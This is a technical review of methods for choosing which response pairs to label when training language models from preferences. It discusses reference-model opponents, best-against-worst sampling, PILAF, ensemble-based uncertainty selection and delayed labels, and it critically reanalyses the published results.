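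Suppose the reference model's answer to a prompt scores 0 and the current policy writes two kinds of answer, which score 5 and 6. Annotators who compare the two kinds directly prefer the better one 73% of the time, and about 15 labels are enough to put it ahead by two standard errors. Against the reference answer, the two kinds win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and telling those win rates apart takes about 4,100 labels. If the policy's answers scored 7 and 8, it would take about 30,000. Each extra point of lead over the reference multiplies the number of labels needed by about 2.7, because the factor p(1−p) in the information formula shrinks exponentially.

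Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, traced a weakness in earlier theory to this effect. The number of labels that earlier methods needed for a guaranteed result grew exponentially with R_max, the width of the range of possible rewards. The new method draws the second response from a recent policy and replaces that opponent at intervals. The proof works when the current response leads by at most 1 point, which corresponds to a win rate of 73%. Meta similarly paired each Llama 2 version with the previous one, so this figure gives a rough idea of when such an opponent has become too weak. The number of labels needed for the new guarantee grows with the seventh power of the range. That is an improvement for very wide ranges, but at a range of 10, ignoring constants, 10⁷ is still far more than e¹⁰.

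They also compared the two cheapest rules in a separate test. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with ordinary direct preference optimisation, and a reward model called GRM-Llama3-8B labelled the pairs. The same reward model then scored the results, apparently on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test set. These are the figures as they appear in the paper:

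| Round | Source of the two responses | Win rate over the starting model | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both from the current policy | 86.95% | −3.35 |
| 2 | Current policy and reference model | 86.83% | −4.09 |
| 3 | Both from the current policy | 91.24% | −2.63 |
| 3 | Current policy and reference model | 89.44% | −0.02 |

The last two rewards are almost certainly swapped. The paper's main results list a reward of −0.02 and a win rate of 91.30% for the third round of ordinary training, and its text says that the policy trained with reference responses stagnated. If the two figures are switched, drawing both responses from the current policy gave a reward 0.7 points higher than training with reference responses after two rounds, and 2.6 points higher after three. If the reward model's scores fit the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that scores 2.6 points higher than another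 on the same prompt has a 93% chance of winning a direct comparison.

The win rates suggest a much smaller difference. A gap of 1.8 percentage points on 805 prompts is little more than one standard error. But both policies beat the starting model so often that the win rate over it can hardly separate them, which is the same defect the labels have. The average reward is the better measure here, although it comes from one run of each kind.

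On the corrected figures, the policy trained with reference responses still gained 1.5 points in the third round, compared with 3.3 for the other policy. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the first policy had stopped improving is therefore too strong. Their full method, which also adds a term to the loss to encourage exploration, finished at 0.61, only 0.6 points above ordinary training with both responses from the current policy. Avoiding the weak reference responses raised the score about four times as much as everything else in the method.

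### Best against worst

In 2024, Dong and colleagues paired responses whose scores were as far apart as possible. In each round, the current policy wrote several responses to each of 20,000 prompts, half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. A reward model ranked the responses to each prompt, and the top and bottom ones became the training pair. They report 8 responses per prompt in their description of the method but 16 in their account of data generation. Nobody labelled the pairs, because the ranking already showed which response was better.

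The reasoning came from the theory of exploration. The two sources should differ as much as possible, so that comparing them reveals something new, but neither should stray far from the current policy. Best-of-n sampling meets the second condition because its KL divergence from the policy it samples is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for n = 8. After three rounds, the policy had a length-corrected win rate of 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 22.5% for one trained once on an existing dataset. But the two policies differed in where the responses came from and in the number of rounds as well as in the pairing, so it's impossible to say what the pairing contributed without a run on two random responses.

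One drawback is that a reward model's errors are concentrated among its highest and lowest scores. Dong and colleagues' reward model gave longer answers only slightly higher scores (the average correlation was 0.06), yet the trained policy wrote much longer answers than the starting model. Subtracting a small length penalty before ranking made answers 42% shorter and raised the length-corrected win rate to 38.1%. However, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that doesn't correct for length, fell from 29.1% to 22.1%.

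The method also makes less sense when people do the labelling. Suppose the scores of a policy's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best and worst of 8 responses would then differ by 2.8 points on average, and annotators would agree with an accurate reward model about 94% of the time. Most of the labelling budget would be spent confirming what the developer already knew. The disagreements would be valuable, because they would show where the reward model is confidently wrong.

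Pukdee and Balcan (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, found that a larger n widens the quality gap within each pair but leaves the responses less well connected to one another by comparisons. If every pair matches an excellent answer with a terrible one, the data contains little information about how two decent answers compare. They recommend a large n when labeling is the bottleneck and a small n when the bottleneck is generating responses. They also advise shaping the pool to include responses that fall between the ones a developer most needs to compare.

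The chosen and rejected responses can be picked from different numbers of samples. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that direct preference optimisation worked best when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the average, and that raising the chosen response's score improved results up to a point. Its recipe uses a reward model to pick the best of all n samples and the worst of only 5, so extra samples improve the chosen response without making the rejected one extremely bad. The recipe matches the finding only loosely, since the lowest of 5 normally distributed scores is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean.

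### How PILAF shifts the policy in two directions

Best-against-worst sampling rests on a rule of thumb. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derived a sampling rule from what the labels are for. (The name stands for policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback.) A developer wants a policy with a high value of

J = average true reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model.

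The true reward is hidden, so training lowers a loss on labelled pairs instead of raising J directly. When both responses come from the current policy, the model update that lowers this loss fastest is generally not the one that raises J fastest. PILAF chooses the pairs so that the two updates point in nearly the same direction.

The argument uses the fact that direct preference optimisation treats the policy as a reward model in its own right. The policy's implied score for a response y is

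r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

For a pair of responses A and B, let z be the gap between their implied scores and z* the true gap. Write ∇z for the change in the model's parameters that raises z fastest. Leaving out constants, the two directions are

- to raise J: the average of (z* − z) × ∇z over pairs from the current policy;
- to lower the loss: the average of (σ(z*) − σ(z)) × ∇z over the labelled pairs.

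They differ only in the sigmoid. If z is close to z*, then σ(z*) − σ(z) is roughly p(1−p) × (z* − z), where p = σ(z). The loss therefore gives too little weight to pairs with a wide implied gap.

Sampling can cancel this factor. If each pair turns up 1/(p(1−p)) times as often as it would under the current policy, the two averages agree. That quantity can also be written as

1/(p(1−p)) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z),

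and the sum translates directly into a way of drawing pairs. The 2 stands for drawing both responses from the current policy. The other two terms stand for drawing one response from each of two shifted policies, in either order:

π⁺(y) ∝ π(y) × e^r(y) and π⁻(y) ∝ π(y) × e^(−r(y)).

The first shifted policy gives more probability to responses that training has already made more likely, and the second gives more to those it has made less likely. In the exact method, the share of pairs drawn from the shifted policies depends on how much the implied scores vary. For normally distributed scores, the share is 56% at a standard deviation of 0.5 and 73% at a standard deviation of 1. The practical version always draws half of the pairs from the shifted policies and omits the weight that the theory assigns to each prompt.

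A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't sample directly from a formula about whole responses. Feng and colleagues apply the shift at each token instead. If h and h_ref are the logits of the two models (their raw scores for each possible next token, before conversion to probabilities), then

π⁺ = softmax((1 + β)h − βh_ref) and π⁻ = softmax((1 − β)h + βh_ref).

Suppose the current policy gives one token a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%, while the reference model gives them 30% and 70%. With β = 0.1, π⁺ picks the first token 63% of the time and π⁻ picks it 57% of the time. This shift is small, but shifts can add up over the hundreds of tokens in a response. The token-level rule is an approximation, because the exact formula depends on the whole response and the rule doesn't account for later tokens. PILAF is related to the reference-model rule, because π⁻ would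 be the reference model at β = 1. At β = 0.1, π⁻ is only slightly closer to the reference model than the current policy is.

PILAF deliberately collects more pairs with wide gaps, which seems to contradict the case against lopsided pairs, but both arguments start from the same factor p(1−p). Chen and colleagues avoid pairs in which this factor is small, whereas PILAF collects more of them to make up for how little each one corrects. The extra pairs can still be useful because their gaps are the ones the policy implies, and some of those are wrong. However, the derivation requires the implied gaps to be close to the true ones. The bound on the leftover error grows exponentially with the range of rewards, so PILAF's guarantee is weakest where pairs are most lopsided.

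### What PILAF achieved

Feng and colleagues tested the method on a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and red-teaming data. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, replaced the annotators. It received two responses at a time and returned only a choice. The same reward model later scored the trained policies on about 8,550 test prompts.

The experiments compared PILAF with three other sampling rules. Their version of best-against-worst used the policy's own implied scores to pick the top and bottom of 8 responses, and the Skywork reward model then labelled the pair. The current-against-reference rule was tested with a modified loss, so its results don't isolate the effect of sampling.

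In the first setting, the policy trained in rounds, with about 161,000 prompts and one labelled pair for each. PILAF has no effect in the first round, because the policy and the reference model are identical and every implied score is zero, so all the runs shared an ordinary first round and differed only in the second round. In the second setting, Skywork labelled new pairs at every training step. The third setting was the same, except that training started from a policy that had overfitted to an old dataset.

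| Rule | Reward, rounds | KL, rounds | Reward, every step | KL, every step | Reward, overfitted start | KL, overfitted start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current against current | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −3.95 | 39.9 |
| Best against worst | −10.13 | 32.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −4.49 | 27.9 |
| Current against reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −6.00 | 18.2 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −3.54 | 26.5 |

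PILAF had the highest reward in every setting, and also the highest J, which is the reward minus a tenth of the KL divergence from the reference model. The gains in reward were modest. In the test with rounds, PILAF's reward was 0.36 points higher than the usual rule's, a gap at which the simulated annotator would choose PILAF's response 59% of the time. Its lead on J was 1.38 points, but about three quarters of that came from staying closer to the reference model. A developer who cares mainly about quality, and uses as weak a KL penalty as Anthropic did, would gain less than the headline result suggests. The paper gives no error margins for the differences between rules.

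Feng and colleagues also reported a saving of more than 40% in annotation and computing costs, because PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training. That supports the saving in computing, at least for training, but not the saving in labels. In the test with rounds, Skywork labelled every pair before training began, and each run went through the data twice, so a run that stops at 60% has already used every label once. Feng and colleagues would have had to train on a smaller set to show that PILAF needs fewer labels.

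Policies trained with fresh labels at every step finished four to five points higher than those trained in rounds, whichever sampling rule they used. That gap is more than ten times PILAF's advantage in the test with rounds. The two settings also used different sampling temperatures and may have had different starting policies, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of fresh labels. But it suggests that a team with limited engineering time might do better to shorten its rounds before refining how it samples pairs.

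For teams that train a separate reward model, Feng and colleagues proposed shifting the policy in the same way, but they tested only direct preference optimisation.

### Drawing more responses than annotators compare

PILAF changes how the model writes the two responses. Another approach leaves generation alone, draws a larger pool for each prompt and chooses which pairs to label. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, worked this out for a first round, when there are no labels to guide the choice. They proved that the shortfall in J after training on n labels is proportional, within constant factors, to

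(1/n) × trace(I Σ⁻¹).

Here I measures how strongly each direction in the model's parameters affects what it writes, and Σ measures how much the chosen pairs differ in that direction. The best set of pairs differs most in the directions where an error would harm the policy most. Unlike the information formula for reward models, Σ has no factor p(1−p). This omission is harmless at the start of training, when every implied gap is zero, but later it would overrate pairs in which one response is strongly favored.

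In simulations with artificial rewards, they compared this design with drawing pairs at random from the pool and with drawing each response according to its probability under the reference model. The last method, which resembles ordinary sampling, did worst. When the model gave a few responses very high probability, most pairs compared those few, and adding labels hardly helped. Random pairs did better, and the calculated design did best.

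Their language model tests were smaller or less direct. In one, GPT-2 wrote eight continuations for each of 175 film review prompts, and a sentiment classifier provided the reward. Using the design to choose one pair per prompt gave a better balance of reward against KL divergence than taking an arbitrary pair. The other test used human labels from Anthropic's published data, in which each prompt already had its two responses. The design could only choose which of the 160,800 pairs to keep, so the result is more about selecting prompts than sampling responses. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on half or 60% of the pairs did better, as judged by GPT-4.1, when the design chose the pairs than when they were chosen arbitrarily.

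### When the current policy is its own opponent

Drawing both responses from the current policy avoids weak opponents, but over several rounds it can make the policy narrower. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed this for identity preference optimisation, a relative of direct preference optimisation. Its ideal policy has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(W(y)/β),

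where W(y) is the share of comparisons that y would win against responses from the sampler.

Suppose three answers have true scores of 1, 0 and −4, and the reference model writes the first two equally often. If the sampler nearly always writes the worst answer, the best answer wins about 99% of its comparisons and the second best about 98%. With β = 0.1, training then makes the best answer only 1.12 times as likely as the second best. If the sampler instead writes the two good answers equally often, the best wins 62% of its comparisons and the second best wins 38%, and training makes the best ten times as likely as the second best. Comparing answers with stronger opponents therefore trains the policy to distinguish between good answers, but it also concentrates probability on one of them. The sampler then writes that answer even more often in the next round.

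The researchers proved that such a loop can drive the policy towards a single response when each round samples mostly from the latest policy and makes large updates. If preferences form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the policy can oscillate instead. Sampling mostly C makes B look best, sampling mostly B then makes A look best, and sampling mostly A leads back to C. Mixing in responses from other sources and replacing the reference model more slowly can keep training stable. The proofs assume exact preference probabilities, so they don't account for noise in real labels.

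When both responses in a pair come from the current policy, annotators also never see the kinds of answers it has stopped writing or never wrote. If every answer in the household-repair example now contains padding, these pairs can't teach the reward model that padding is bad, but pairing a padded answer with a short one from the reference model would.

The experiments give limited support for using the reference model this way. In Feng and colleagues' three settings and in Chen and colleagues' third round, policies trained with reference responses earned 0.35 to 2.6 points less reward than those trained only on pairs of their own responses. In Feng and colleagues' tests, they stayed closer to the reference model, which was enough to give them a higher J in two of the three settings. The runs with reference responses used one in every pair. Using one in fewer pairs, perhaps one in ten, might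 be enough to expose a fault that the policy's own responses share, with little loss of reward.

There is better evidence for responses from other models, provided the policy is still weak. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained several models for two rounds, each time on pairs the model had written itself or on pairs from UltraFeedback's wide pool. PairRM, a small model that compares two responses, labelled both kinds. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that began with only supervised fine-tuning:

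| First round | Second round | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 8.1% |
| Outside pairs | – | 20.8% |
| Own pairs | – | 13.7% |
| Outside pairs | Outside pairs | 23.8% |
| Outside pairs | Own pairs | 33.3% |
| Own pairs | Outside pairs | 22.2% |
| Own pairs | Own pairs | 19.2% |

Zephyr improved most when it was trained first on pairs of responses from other models and then on pairs of its own. Its answers averaged 824 characters at the start, 1,903 after a round on outside pairs, and 1,278 after a round on its own. Part of what it learned from the outside pairs was evidently to give fuller answers, which it had rarely done before. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a more thoroughly trained model, did better with its own pairs in both rounds, as it had in *InCo-DPO*. The small models Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B did better with outside pairs throughout, although many of the differences were under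 two percentage points.

Sun, Li and colleagues suggested that a weak model needs varied responses and a stronger one needs high-quality responses. To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than those in UltraFeedback but less varied. In the first round, the Llama pairs added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the UltraFeedback pairs. In the second round, after a first round on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback pairs. Zephyr's own pairs added 12.5 points in the second round, so even good responses from other models were no longer the best choice.

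Sun, Li and colleagues also proposed a test for when to switch. For each prompt, PairRM compares the policy's two responses with the two outside ones. If the outside responses win more than half of these comparisons, the policy should train on them, and otherwise on its own. With direct preference optimisation, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. In the other case, Zephyr had just trained for a round on its own pairs and its responses won 58% of the comparisons, but outside pairs still helped it more. With SLiC-HF, another method that trains the policy directly on labelled pairs, the test was right in 8 of 9 cases. The one failure was more serious, because after a round on outside pairs the test favoured Llama-3's own responses, and training on them cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. With human annotators, a team could run the same test on a few hundred prompts at the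 start of each round.

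## Google DeepMind's selection of pairs by uncertainty

Google DeepMind researchers estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each possible pair of responses, and collect labels on the most uncertain pair. In 2026 they reported that this method, combined with constant retraining, needed less than a tenth as many labels as training on the starting model's responses. Best-against-worst sampling picks pairs by a model's scores, and PILAF shifts the policy according to its own probabilities, but neither method accounts for how reliable those numbers are.

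### Two reasons for a prediction of 50%

A reward model can predict an even split between two responses for two reasons. It may have trained on many similar pairs that divided annotators evenly, in which case more labels would only confirm the split. Or it may have trained on no similar pairs, in which case a few labels could move the prediction to 95% or 5%. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck. An ordinary network outputs 50% both when the drawing is ambiguous and when the network is undertrained.

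Predicting two people's answers together helps show whether the network's uncertainty comes from an ambiguous drawing or a lack of data. The first person's answer doesn't help predict the second's if the drawing is ambiguous, but it should largely determine the prediction if the network only lacks data.

An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, called the epistemic index. If its output changes with the index, the network has uncertainty that more data could reduce. The simplest version is an ensemble of several reward models, where the index selects one of them. The models start from different random weights and train on the same labels, so their outputs become similar where labels are plentiful and still differ elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues used three reward models in this way in 2017, with mixed results.

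Suppose three reward models score four answers to a household-repair question. Answers A and B are good, C leaves out a step, and D is padded. Annotators have seldom compared an answer that leaves out a step with one that is padded.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| B | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Each model gives a probability p that the first answer in a pair wins. If p̄ is the average over the models, the uncertainty about the label splits into two parts:

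p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The first part is noise, which would remain even if the team knew which model was right. The second is disagreement between the models, which labels can reduce.

| Pair | Three predictions | Average | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60%, 40%, 52% | 51% | 0.243 | 0.007 |
| C against D | 95%, 5%, 50% | 50% | 0.113 | 0.137 |
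| A against C | 88%, 99%, 97% | 95% | 0.048 | 0.002 |

The first two pairs have almost the same average, so a single reward model would treat them alike. But noise makes up 97% of the uncertainty about A and B, while more than half of the uncertainty about C and D is disagreement.

A rule called infomax picks the pair the models disagree on most, here C and D. Labeling that pair would give the reward model a lot of information, but it wouldn't help find the best answer, because all three models score both C and D below A and B. Double Thompson sampling picks a model at random and takes the answer that model scores highest, then repeats this until it has a different second answer. In this example it always compares A with B. Those labels are relevant to which answer is best, but each one is mostly noise.

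### Choosing among a fixed model's responses

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared these rules in a simulation. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and each rule picked two. A scoring model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human labels then chose between them. The researchers made its choices noisy, so that when shown the same pair twice, it made the same choice only about 62% of the time. Two people would agree about that often on a pair that splits annotators 75 to 25. The researchers attributed most such noise to differences between annotators.

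Google DeepMind's researchers updated a reward model after every 32 labels. For most of the rules for choosing pairs, this model was an ensemble of ten small networks. They measured success by using the reward model to pick the best of 100 responses. They never trained Gemini Nano, so the experiment tested the choice of pairs with the policy held fixed.

Double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth as many labels to match the win rate that random pairs reached with 30,000. Infomax did well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggested that it kept collecting information that didn't help to identify good responses. The best rule without an ensemble, which favoured responses with high predicted rewards, also did worse than double Thompson sampling. For one prompt, both of these methods at some point ranked the wrong response first. The ensemble's range of predictions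 still included the right order, and further labels corrected its ranking, but the single reward model's ranking stayed wrong.

The ensemble predicted individual labels about as well as a single reward model, but it was much better at predicting several labels jointly. A team that checked only accuracy on individual labels would have seen no reason to use an ensemble.

### Updating both models after every 64 choices

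Two years later, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained the policy as well. They used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. Each cycle of their method runs as follows:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts, choosing each token from the five most probable.
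2. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the outcome of all 120 possible pairs for each prompt, and the system picks the pair on which the predictions vary most.
3. A labeller chooses the better response in each of the 64 pairs.
4. The system updates the reward model with these labels.
5. It updates the policy using the new reward model, and the next cycle begins.

The 100 networks share one language model, so the reward model has under 5% more parameters than an ordinary one. Each member adds the output of a trained network to that of a random network that never changes. The random networks make the members' predictions differ until training on labels makes them agree. A separate output, without the random networks, provides the reward for training the policy.

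Asghari and colleagues call this information-directed exploration, but step 2 is essentially the infomax rule that had fallen behind in 2024. They don't compare it with double Thompson sampling or explain the change, which was possibly made because the responses now come from the policy in training. As the policy improves, it writes fewer poor answers like C and D, so there are fewer chances to waste labels on them. In 2024 the responses came from a model that never improved, and only the top one of 100 counted.

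A better rule may exist. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that choosing pairs purely for information isn't the best approach even with paid annotators, who don't mind reading a poor response. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proposes a compromise that seeks labels only on the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy.

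The DeepMind team published examples of the pairs its rule would pick. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair "positive" and "Neutral" had the most disagreement, and the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." had the least. The researchers made these examples with the initial reward model, before any labels, so the disagreement came from random networks reacting to differences in the text. The examples show that the rule avoids near-copies, but they don't show that it finds gaps in what the model has learned from labels.

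### The affirmative nudge

Earlier methods that updated the policy continuously tended to collapse after a while, with the win rate falling steeply. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided this but gave worse results. Asghari and colleagues instead made a small change to the training signal. For a response Y compared with Y′, the signal is

p(Y preferred to Y′) − 1/2 + ε,

where p is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive number, the affirmative nudge. A positive signal makes Y more probable and a negative one makes it less so.

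The system uses each pair in both orders. If p is 0.7 and there is no nudge, the better response gets a signal of +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. With an illustrative nudge of 0.05, the signals are +0.25 and −0.15, so the pair as a whole becomes more probable.

The researchers don't explain why this prevents the collapse, but their sampling method suggests a reason. If the policy sampled from all tokens, adding a constant to every signal would have no effect on average, because the upward pushes on its own randomly drawn responses would cancel out. But it samples only from the five most probable tokens at each step, so on randomly drawn responses the added constant raises the combined probability of those five and lowers that of all the others. This may stop probability from shifting to unlikely tokens that never appear in training and so never receive a negative signal.

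The penalty for drifting uses a moving average of the policy's own recent parameters as its reference, instead of the usual fixed model. This limits sudden changes but lets the policy move far from its starting point over time.

The labeller saw only about a quarter of the pairs used to train the policy. In each cycle, the policy also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to the 64 labelled prompts, and on two such pairs for each of 64 other prompts. The method thus saves labels partly by relying heavily on the reward model, which must be accurate on the policy's latest responses. Updating the policy without a reward model gave clearly worse results.

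### Fresh responses and chosen pairs

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues compared four variants, which help to separate the causes:

| Variant | Model that writes the responses | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model throughout | Random |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Random |
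| Online | The latest policy, updated every 64 labels | Random |
| Information-directed | The latest policy, updated every 64 labels | Most disagreement |

The periodic and online variants both did much better than offline training, and information-directed exploration did better still. The comparison between the online and information-directed variants best isolates the effect of pair choice, because they differ in little else. The information-directed reward model also has a more complex output layer, but the researchers found that this didn't help the other variants.

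Besides using fresher responses, the online variant has the nudge and trains its policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, whereas the offline variant uses random pairs. Some of the online variant's advantage may come from these other two changes. The researchers plotted the four results as curves and gave a numerical saving only for the full method, so the tenfold figure can't be divided precisely between fresh responses and chosen pairs.

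The periodic variant is closest to what Anthropic and Meta did, but it can't show how well rounds work with few labels. It is the same as offline training until it first replaces the response sampler after 25,600 labels, which is more than the 20,000 labels in the full method's main result. Rounds of 2,000 labels might have captured much of the benefit of continuous updating.

The saving also depends on the baseline. A developer who already collects labels in rounds has some of the benefit of fresh responses, and should expect less than a tenfold gain from the full method. The method also requires 16 responses from the policy for each labelled pair instead of two, which is worthwhile when people do the labelling but less so when a cheap model does.

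Liu and colleagues treat fresh responses and active choice of which to compare as separate requirements for using labels efficiently. Their method combines the two using a form of Thompson sampling. It achieved higher win rates with fewer labels than earlier methods on models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. These tests also used simulated choices.

### Simulated choices and a projection to a billion labels

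The 2026 experiment used a simulator instead of human annotators. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored the two responses, and the simulator then chose one at random using the Bradley–Terry formula. The noise in these choices depended only on the gap between the two scores, and the underlying preferences never formed cycles. The simulation did not account for annotators getting tired or missing hidden errors.

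This may overstate the benefit of selection by disagreement in particular. If two responses differ in a subtle way, the ensemble may disagree about them because past annotators often missed the difference. More labels from inattentive people would add little, even if the pair looks informative. The same simulator also judged the trained policies, so a policy that learned the simulator's quirks would have scored well. A test with human judges would show how much of the improvement people notice.

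The paper also projects that the full method with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion. To get this figure, the researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rate after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each method. Setting the two curves equal gives a simple relation, in which the number of offline labels required is proportional to a power of the number used by the full method. Taking the two published comparisons as exact (20,000 for 200,000, and 1 million for 1 billion), the power is about 2.2. Each doubling of labels in the full method would then be worth about 4.5 times as many offline.

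The projected saving depends heavily on this power. If it were 1.5, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 70-fold, and if it were 1, the saving would stay at tenfold. The training set had only 200,000 prompts with one label each, so the offline curve extends to 5,000 times as many labels as the data contained. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, also treats the local result as much more solid than the projection.

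The formula also assumes that, with enough labels, both methods would approach a win rate of 100% over the starting model. If Ackermann and colleagues are right, offline training could level off because its reward model stays inaccurate on new responses. In that case, no number of labels would let it match the full method, and the true saving would be unlimited. But the full method might level off too, since all the curves flattened in the 2024 experiment. The researchers attributed this to the limited capacity of their reward models.

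### Using past comparisons to steer the policy

An ensemble isn't the only way to estimate what the labels have not covered. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate it from the responses that annotators have already compared. Their method, DEPO, describes each pair by its feature difference d, taken from the language model's internal representation of the two responses. It then adds up the past pairs:

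V = λI + Σ d dᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to √(dᵀV⁻¹d). This is close to the information formula for reward models, without the factor p(1−p).

Suppose 99 past pairs each differed only in length, by one unit. With λ = 1, a new pair that differs by one unit of length has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one that differs by one unit of tone has an uncertainty of 1. The tone pair would therefore get a bonus ten times as large.

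DEPO adds this bonus to the objective of direct preference optimisation rather than using it to choose pairs from a pool. This slows the policy's shift away from kinds of response that annotators have seldom compared. The next pair is then two samples from the policy, and generating them takes far less compute than generating 16.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with labels from a reward model. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with labels from running the programs on tests. POPO, Chen and colleagues' method, avoids weak opponents, and XPO is an earlier method with a different bonus.

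| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average reward | Easy code | Medium code | Hard code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | 36.1% | −0.02 | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 38.2% | 0.64 | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| POPO | 40.1% | 0.60 | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 0.66 | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

DEPO came first throughout, and its pairs covered more directions in the feature space than the other methods' pairs. But the uncertainty bonus probably did not produce all of the gain. Zhang and colleagues scale the bonus so that a typical one is about 0.02, which would raise a predicted win rate only from 50% to 50.5%. The bonus can therefore matter only for pairs many times more uncertain than usual. In a separate test of samplers, DEPO with what appear to be the same settings had an average reward of 0.21 instead of 0.66, a difference much larger than its lead over POPO.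 The coding results are stronger evidence, although the paper gives no error margins for them.

### When labels arrive late

DeepMind's method updates both models after every 64 labels, so collecting 20,000 labels involves about 310 updates. If each comparison takes five minutes and 64 annotators work at once, the labelling alone takes about 26 hours. The annotators must also wait while the models update and write new responses. If a vendor instead delivered one batch of labels a week, 310 updates would take about six years.

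OpenAI's 2019 team stopped labelling continuously for similar reasons, one of which was that the reward model was trained on careless labels before anyone had checked them. Selecting pairs by uncertainty could make careless labels more harmful, because it picks the pairs whose labels change the reward model most.

Larger batches would make the schedule easier to meet but the selection less effective. DeepMind's rule chooses the pair for each prompt separately, so many pairs in a batch can test the same thing. In the toy example, suppose every prompt in a batch produces a pair like C and D, where one answer is missing a step and the other is padded. If the first five annotators all prefer the answer with the missing step, and the three models were equally plausible beforehand, model 1 is 96% likely to be the right one. Most of the other 59 labels would confirm this. Real prompts vary more,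 but a weekly batch of several thousand labels would still contain many repeats.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the problem of late labels theoretically in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*. Their upper limit on the total loss from choosing worse responses grows in proportion to the longest delay allowed and in inverse proportion to the share of labels that arrive in time. In tests on artificial data and on choosing prompts for a language model, correcting for late labels worked better than ignoring them until they arrived or filling in the reward model's guesses. They did not test the correction on training a language model's policy.

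Their algorithm includes a step that would also help with large batches. It adds each chosen pair to a matrix like DEPO's V without waiting for the label, because the matrix depends only on which responses are compared. After choosing one pair that compares a response missing a step with a padded one, a team could lower the estimated uncertainty for similar pairs and move on to a different question. An ensemble can't do this directly, because its members' predictions converge only after training on the label. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly combines choosing informative pairs with "lazy updates" to reduce annotators' workload.

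Chatbots can also collect labels quickly by showing live users two responses and asking which is better. Liu and colleagues point out that the quality of both responses then matters, because users want good answers. This favours double Thompson sampling, which shows only responses that might be the best, over infomax, which may show two poor ones.

Asghari and colleagues did not test rounds of a few thousand labels in which the ensemble chooses the pairs. This would be the most useful variant for a team with paid annotators, because it would show how much of the saving remains when the ensemble must choose all of a round's pairs before the reward model can learn from any of that round's answers.

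## Close pairs or pairs far apart in quality

When a team generates more responses than it can label, it must decide how far apart in quality the two responses in a pair should be. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour near-ties, pairs in which it is still unclear which response is better. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports much better fine-tuned models when one response is clearly worse than the other.

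### Labelling the pairs whose winner is in doubt

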